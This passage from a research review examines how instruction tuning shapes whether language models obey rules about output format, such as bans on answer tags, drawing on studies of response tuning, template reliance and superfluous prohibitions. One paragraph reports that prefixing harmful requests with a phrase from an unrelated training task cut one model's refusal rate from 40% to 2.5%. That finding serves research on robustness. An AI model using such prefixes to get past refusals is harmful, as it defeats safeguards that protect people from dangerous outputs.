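All the models ran at 4-bit precision, which saves memory but can change a model's behaviour. The models with about 70 billion parameters were also given only 5% of the questions, or around 600 from MMLU-Pro. Sampling error on that many questions is up to about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the largest differences in the table.

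### Size or training recipe?

In the Llama rows, the drop from 90.2% to 15.0% with letters may have little to do with size, although the small models seem to follow the instruction better than the large ones. The 1B and 3B models belong to the 3.2 release and the 8B model belongs to 3.1, and Meta may have changed the training data or the tuning between releases.

Three of the models allow a rough separation of the two effects. Going from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 70B changes the size within one release, and going on to Llama 3.3 70B changes the release at one size. For letters, this gives

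$$\underbrace{16.2 - 15.0}_{\text{total: } +1.2} = \underbrace{(32.2 - 15.0)}_{\text{size: } +17.2} + \underbrace{(16.2 - 32.2)}_{\text{release: } -16.0}.$$

Compliance rose with size and then fell by nearly as much with the new release, so comparing only the first and last models would hide most of the effect of size. For Roman numerals, the larger size added 1.3 points and the new release added 5.9.

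Other studies, including the comma experiments, compare this same pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), the smaller model included required keywords in 90.4% of cases and the larger one in 89.4%. The near tie could mean that size doesn't matter for this rule, or that two larger effects cancelled out. *MemToC* (2026), which tested how models handle tools that return wrong answers, treats its 70B result as only descriptive because that model differs from the smaller ones in model generation and numerical precision as well as size.

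Comparisons across families are even harder to interpret. OLMo 2 1B used valid letters in 99.9% of its outputs, far more often than either 70B Llama, but this does not show that being small helps a model answer with a letter. McKenzie and colleagues similarly warn about comparing families by training computation, because developers divide it differently between parameters and data.

Models of the same size can differ just as much. Mistral's 7B model went from 24.8% to 69.3% on letters between versions 0.1 and 0.3. *Memory vs. Context?* found that post-training can push models of similar size in opposite directions. On questions about who wrote a book, post-training made Qwen3-8B 59.8 points less likely to give a memorised answer that contradicted the prompt, and Ministral-3-8B 61.6 points more likely.

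Instruction tuning had made models worse at learning reversed labels from examples, but training can also target this weakness directly. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training in which the labels are arbitrary symbols, so a model has to learn their meaning from the prompt. This training restored the ability to follow reversed labels at every model size tested, although it included no reversed labels.

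Even models from a single release may differ in more than size, as the PaLM models do. To measure how size affects compliance with a tag ban, researchers would have to train several sizes on the same data, tune them in the same way and record how often each prints the tag when there is no ban. Otherwise, a larger model might break the ban more often only because its training rewarded the tag more heavily.

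## What instruction tuning teaches: three kinds of experiment

Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same rule, so much of the difference must come from training. There are two main accounts of what instruction tuning contributes. According to the elicitation account, a base model has already learned from pretraining how answers relate to requests, and tuning only brings this ability out. According to the surface-pattern account, tuning ties certain kinds of response to familiar wording and formats, so a model can seem to follow instructions while using little of their meaning.

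The accounts predict different things about a rule that never appeared in training. If tuning brings out a general ability, the model should follow the new rule about as often as an equally difficult rule from training, and rewording it should matter little. If tuning teaches surface patterns, compliance should fall as the rule becomes less like the training data, and a new rule in familiar wording might trigger the response learned for that wording. Both accounts can be partly true. Pretraining might enable a model to interpret a ban on `<answer>` tags, but tuning might still make the tag so likely that the model outputs it anyway.

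### Training on answers without the requests

Instruction tuning normally teaches a model the probability of a response given an instruction, $p(y \mid x)$. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt and three colleagues at Stanford taught models only the probability of the response, $p(y)$. They took LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with good responses, and replaced every instruction with an empty string. Hewitt had expected this "response tuning" to produce a nonsense model.

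They also tuned models on single tasks, such as writing a poem for a given title. A judge model then compared each model's answers to ordinary requests with answers from a normally tuned version of the same base model. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
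| School mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the success of response tuning. About a tenth of the LIMA responses begin by restating the request, which could have given the model a hint, but OLMo still won 43.3% of the time after the researchers rewrote those responses. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template weren't essential either, since Llama still won 41.8% of the time with the meaningless labels A and B. The possibility that the base models had seen instruction data in pretraining is harder to rule out, although OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any and its results were similar to Llama's.

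Hewitt and colleagues then tested whether base models can already match responses to instructions. For each instruction, they compared the probability a model gave to the real response with the probability it gave to a good response to a different instruction. The base version of Llama gave the real response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. So the base model can usually match a response to its instruction, but it gives even higher probability to text that isn't a response at all.

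This test is too easy to reveal much about rules of form. Shared words may be enough to match a request for tiramisu with a response about tiramisu rather than one about tax. A test of a tag ban would need two responses with the same answer, one with the tag and one without. If adding the ban to the prompt strengthened a base model's preference for the untagged response, the model would already have some grasp of the rule.

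The single-task models are more relevant to the problem of stray tags. Asked for a recipe, the model trained on mathematics wrote something like a recipe, and it used the full style of its training data mainly for requests that resembled mathematics. But most of its other answers still ended with four hash signs and a whole number, the format that dataset uses for final answers. Narrow training produced an ability to respond to new requests, but also a formatting habit that made no sense outside the training task. Hewitt and colleagues describe this from reading the outputs and don't give a count. They also didn't try telling the model to leave the marker out.

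### Three rules in place of training

To find out how small a change could turn a base model into an assistant, the researchers wrote one by hand. Their adapter multiplies the base model's probability for each token $w$ by a factor that depends on a score $r$:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three rules set the score:

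1. The token that ends the response gains $15n/250$ after $n$ tokens. After 100 tokens this is +6, which multiplies its odds by about 400.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. For example, `<` gets −4, "I" gets −5, "should" gets −6 and some markdown symbols get +1.
3. Every token already used gets −1.5, which discourages repetition.

With this adapter and no training, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the tuned model. Removing any one of the rules cut this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules depends on what the request means, so the base model must supply whatever makes the answer relevant. This is good evidence for the elicitation account, although the win rate is well below that of normal tuning. Hewitt doubts that single-task tuning teaches these particular rules, and the adapter shows only that a change this simple can be enough to make a base model follow instructions.

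It also shows how a model can get better at answering requests without getting better at changing its format when asked. The adapter makes `<` about 55 times less likely relative to other tokens, whatever the user wants, so it would help the model obey a ban on `<answer>` tags but make it less likely to produce them on request. The published code also seems to apply the repetition penalty to words in the request, although the paper mentions only words in the response. If so, the penalty would make any word named in a ban somewhat less likely, as may have happened in the Taboo games.

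Tuning could equally add a fixed preference *for* a tag. The tuned model would then break a ban on that tag more often than the base model, even though it responded to the ban just as strongly. The larger model in the earlier example behaved this way when it differed only in having a stronger habit. In that case, both accounts would be correct about the same model.

### Later evidence for elicitation

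*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) independently tested response tuning on four newer base models and three datasets. Human evaluators accepted about 90% of the answers from response-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and rejected 94% of those from the untuned model. With GPT-4 as the judge, response-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B beat normally tuned ones about 40% of the time, close to Hewitt's figure.

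They also mixed refusals into the training responses, again without the requests. The models learned to refuse harmful requests, and with enough examples they did so almost as often as models trained on pairs of requests and responses. The models had to infer which requests to refuse, though the refusals helped by explaining the policy behind them. Of all the response-tuning results, this is the closest to following a rule, because the right response depends on a condition. But the condition concerns the content of a request, and the rule comes from training, whereas a user who bans a tag states a new rule in the prompt.

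An and colleagues read cases in which evaluators preferred the normally tuned model and found that it often chose a format better suited to the request, though they didn't count these cases. Pairing requests with responses, which response tuning leaves out, therefore seems to help with form in particular. Choosing a suitable format is easier than obeying an unusual rule about format, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the 43% win rates would carry over to a test of bans. Nobody seems to have tested a response-tuned model on IFEval or with a list of forbidden words.

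One study of elicitation does use IFEval. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information it takes to get a given score out of a model. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

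the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score with the model's help. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers tried many programs and kept the shortest ones that worked.

The pretrained Olmo 3 7B scored 68.5% on IFEval with its best program, which was about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) long. That is far less than the terabytes of pretraining text, which fits the elicitation account. For the fully trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's post-training included training data for IFEval, which could partly explain why such a short program was enough. The result shows that a pretrained model can learn familiar kinds of rule from little added information,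 but not how well it would follow a kind of rule that neither the program nor the training covered.

The same experiment gives a rough floor for IFEval. The best program reached 26.6% even when it started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, so a model that has never learned much language can evidently pass about a quarter of the checks.

Tuning can also make an existing ability easier to see without strengthening it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models keep track of objects in a story. Instruction tuning raised their scores on explicit questions by up to 52.4 points but didn't raise them on an implicit measure of the same ability, where the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

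### Instructions with the meaning taken out

Another missing-instructions experiment supports the surface-pattern account. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on hundreds of language tasks, each with a written definition. They replaced the definition with a list of the allowed labels for classification tasks and deleted it for most other tasks. Models trained this way did almost as well on new tasks as models trained with the full definitions.

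Much of the benefit of tuning came from learning to answer in the right form. Training on one example per task raised the share of outputs that were allowed labels from 27% to 97%. It raised accuracy from 12.8% to 43%, but picking an allowed label at random would have scored 42.6%. Training on 200 examples per task raised accuracy to only 52%.

This doesn't prove that the models ignored their instructions, because the prompts in the definition experiment also contained two solved examples, from which a model could infer the task. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a wide range of requests, relied more on the definitions. When Kung and Peng removed them from the prompts for tasks that required written answers, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

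The rise from 27% to 97% is the more useful finding for rules about form. Tuning can teach a model an output format with very few examples, long before the model gets good at the task. This helps when the user wants that format, but it may also explain how a habit such as an answer tag forms so early.

### Answering a question that nobody asked

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked at a less obvious cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own pattern. For instance, every fact about a country used the same parts of speech in the same order as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

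The researchers then changed the wording, which they illustrate with a simpler question, "Where is Paris located?" The antonym test keeps the grammar but replaces a key word with one of opposite meaning, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" The disfluent test fills the same grammatical slots with random words, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" A model that still answers "France" to either question is relying on something other than its meaning. The researchers also tried synonyms, and paraphrases with a different sentence structure.

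The table shows how often the models gave the answer from the original fact. "Own" means the prompt used the pattern that went with that kind of fact in training, and "other" means it used a pattern from a different subject area.

| Wording | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
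| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

Reversing a prompt's meaning made almost no difference at any model size. Larger models handled paraphrases better but were no more likely to detect an antonym. The models usually failed when the words were random, so grammar alone wasn't enough. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers were the exception after this training.

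The drop from "own" to "other" is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers wrote every sentence as a vague statement of association so that the wording wouldn't reveal the subject area. A person can have a fundamental association with a country, a profession or a prize, for example. Apart from the name at the start, the sentence pattern was then the only clue to which fact the model should give. Learning the pattern was therefore the right solution to the training task, and a prompt with the wrong pattern is ambiguous. The experiment shows that tuning can tie a response to a sentence pattern, but not how often ordinary tuning does this.

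*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a more gradual version. It varied how often fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as a person's profession, used a fixed template. Accuracy fell as more of these questions used the template, even for people the model had learned about.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained. For a task that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, they sorted patterns by whether OLMo 2 7B had answered correctly with the original wording. With synonyms, the model scored 85% in the patterns where it had succeeded and 48% in the others. Part of this gap follows from the sorting, because a near-identical wording will do worse where the model had already failed. In the successful group, antonyms lowered the score to 46% and random words to 15%. By the researchers' own criteria, a model that relies on grammar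 should have kept high scores on both, so this looks more like reliance on particular words.

Sentence patterns may matter more for refusals. Putting a phrase from an unrelated training task before 1,000 harmful requests cut the refusal rate of OLMo 2 7B Instruct from 40.0% to 2.5%. The phrase is itself an instruction, which may have distracted the model. Random words in the same grammatical pattern lowered the rate to 21.5%, so some of the effect didn't depend on the phrase's meaning. However, putting such random words at the end of the request raised the rate to 54.9%.

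In both the antonym test and a tag ban, a small change in wording calls for a different response, but the model responds as before. A tag ban should be easier to follow, because antonym-test questions such as "Where is Paris undefined?" have no right answer, and the fine-tuning gave the models no practice at saying so.

### A ban that should change nothing

The third kind of experiment uses wording that looks much more like a constraint. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added a phrase such as "without generating unrelated text" to the instruction "Answer the following question". The phrase shouldn't affect the answer, since nobody wants unrelated text anyway. The researchers tried ten words for "unrelated" and replaced "text" with other nouns.

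They tested three models that Google had tuned on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written in fixed instruction templates. Some of the nouns, such as "questions", "articles" and "summaries", were typical of particular FLAN tasks, while others, such as "messages" and "opinions", were not. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and on BBH, a set of harder tasks with more varied answer formats.

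| Added phrase | FLAN-T5 3B, MMLU | FLAN-T5 3B, BBH | FLAN-T5 11B, MMLU | FLAN-T5 11B, BBH | FLAN-UL2 20B, MMLU | FLAN-UL2 20B, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 33.7% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 53.1% | 34.5% |
| With a typical FLAN noun | 45.8% | 26.3% | 45.8% | 31.2% | 33.3% | 14.7% |
| With another noun | 46.8% | 27.6% | 46.3% | 33.1% | 48.3% | 24.2% |

The added phrase lowered every model's score on BBH. Suzuki and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the typical nouns, but for the two FLAN-T5 models the choice of noun changed the score by at most 2 points. The evidence that words from the templates are especially disruptive comes mainly from FLAN-UL2. Even for that model the link is imperfect, since "answers", which is typical of FLAN, lowered the MMLU score by only 1.2 points, while "terms", one of the supposedly harmless nouns, lowered it by 14.8.

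The most damaging noun was "questions", which lowered FLAN-UL2's MMLU score by 35.1 points to 18.0%. Lost knowledge alone would not push the score so far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably writing something other than a valid option. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer in a different format counted as wrong. Much of the drop may therefore come from a change of format, but the paper doesn't report how much.

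One BBH task shows how a word can trigger a format. The 11-billion-parameter model had to answer yes or no to whether a statement about sport was plausible, but it often replied with an option number such as "(II)", although there were no options. The word "plausible" also appears in the template of a FLAN task that does have options. Adding the superfluous phrase made the model answer yes or no more often, and its accuracy *rose* to about 40%.

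This is stronger evidence about form than the experiments with Wikipedia facts, because the output format itself seems to change in response to words that shouldn't affect it. The phrase, which disrupted a task the models could otherwise do, is also worded as a prohibition, and Suzuki and colleagues note that FLAN's templates contain only positive instructions. But the study didn't check whether the models obeyed the phrase, for example by counting unrelated questions in the outputs. A low score therefore shows that the wording interfered with the models' answers, not that they broke the rule.

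FLAN models are also old, and their training was unusually repetitive. Irrelevant text can still affect newer models, though perhaps less destructively. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 3 models and found that prompts unrelated to the task could steer them. Some of these prompts matched or beat the accuracy of longer prompts from PromptWizard, a prompt-writing tool.

### From doing the task to obeying the rule

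Most of these experiments measure whether a model does the task. A tag ban keeps the task the same but requires the model to give up its usual way of presenting the answer, so a model may succeed at one and fail at the other. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) draws a similar distinction between following instructions in general and being able to carry out a particular one. Its example is a person who follows instructions well but can't act on one in an alien language. A tag ban is easy to understand, but the model may still follow its habit instead of the rule.

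*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) shows that tuning can teach a model a habit of wording or format that has nothing to do with its ability. The paper examined why Tülu 3 adds the phrase "I hope it is correct" when it answers mathematics problems with two parts. A subset of the model's fine-tuning data contained that phrase. When the researchers removed the phrase from the data, the trained model never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining. When they changed the number of examples with and without the phrase, its rate in the model's answers also changed. The model had learned roughly how often to add the phrase when answering a certain kind of question, and another model might learn to add a tag in the same way.

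That set-up could test both accounts on a real ban. Researchers could train several copies of a model, vary the share of examples that contain the phrase, and then tell each copy not to use it. They could word the ban in two ways, one that resembles instructions in the tuning data and one that doesn't. If the copies obeyed equally well under either wording and broke the ban more often only as the habit of using the phrase grew stronger, their understanding of the ban would be general and the habit would be the obstacle. If the unfamiliar wording caused many more violations at the same habit strength, their grasp of the rule would depend on surface patterns. The comma experiments couldn't separate these possibilities because they didn't record whether the base models obeyed, and because reinforcement learning on constraints changes both the habits and the range of familiar rules.
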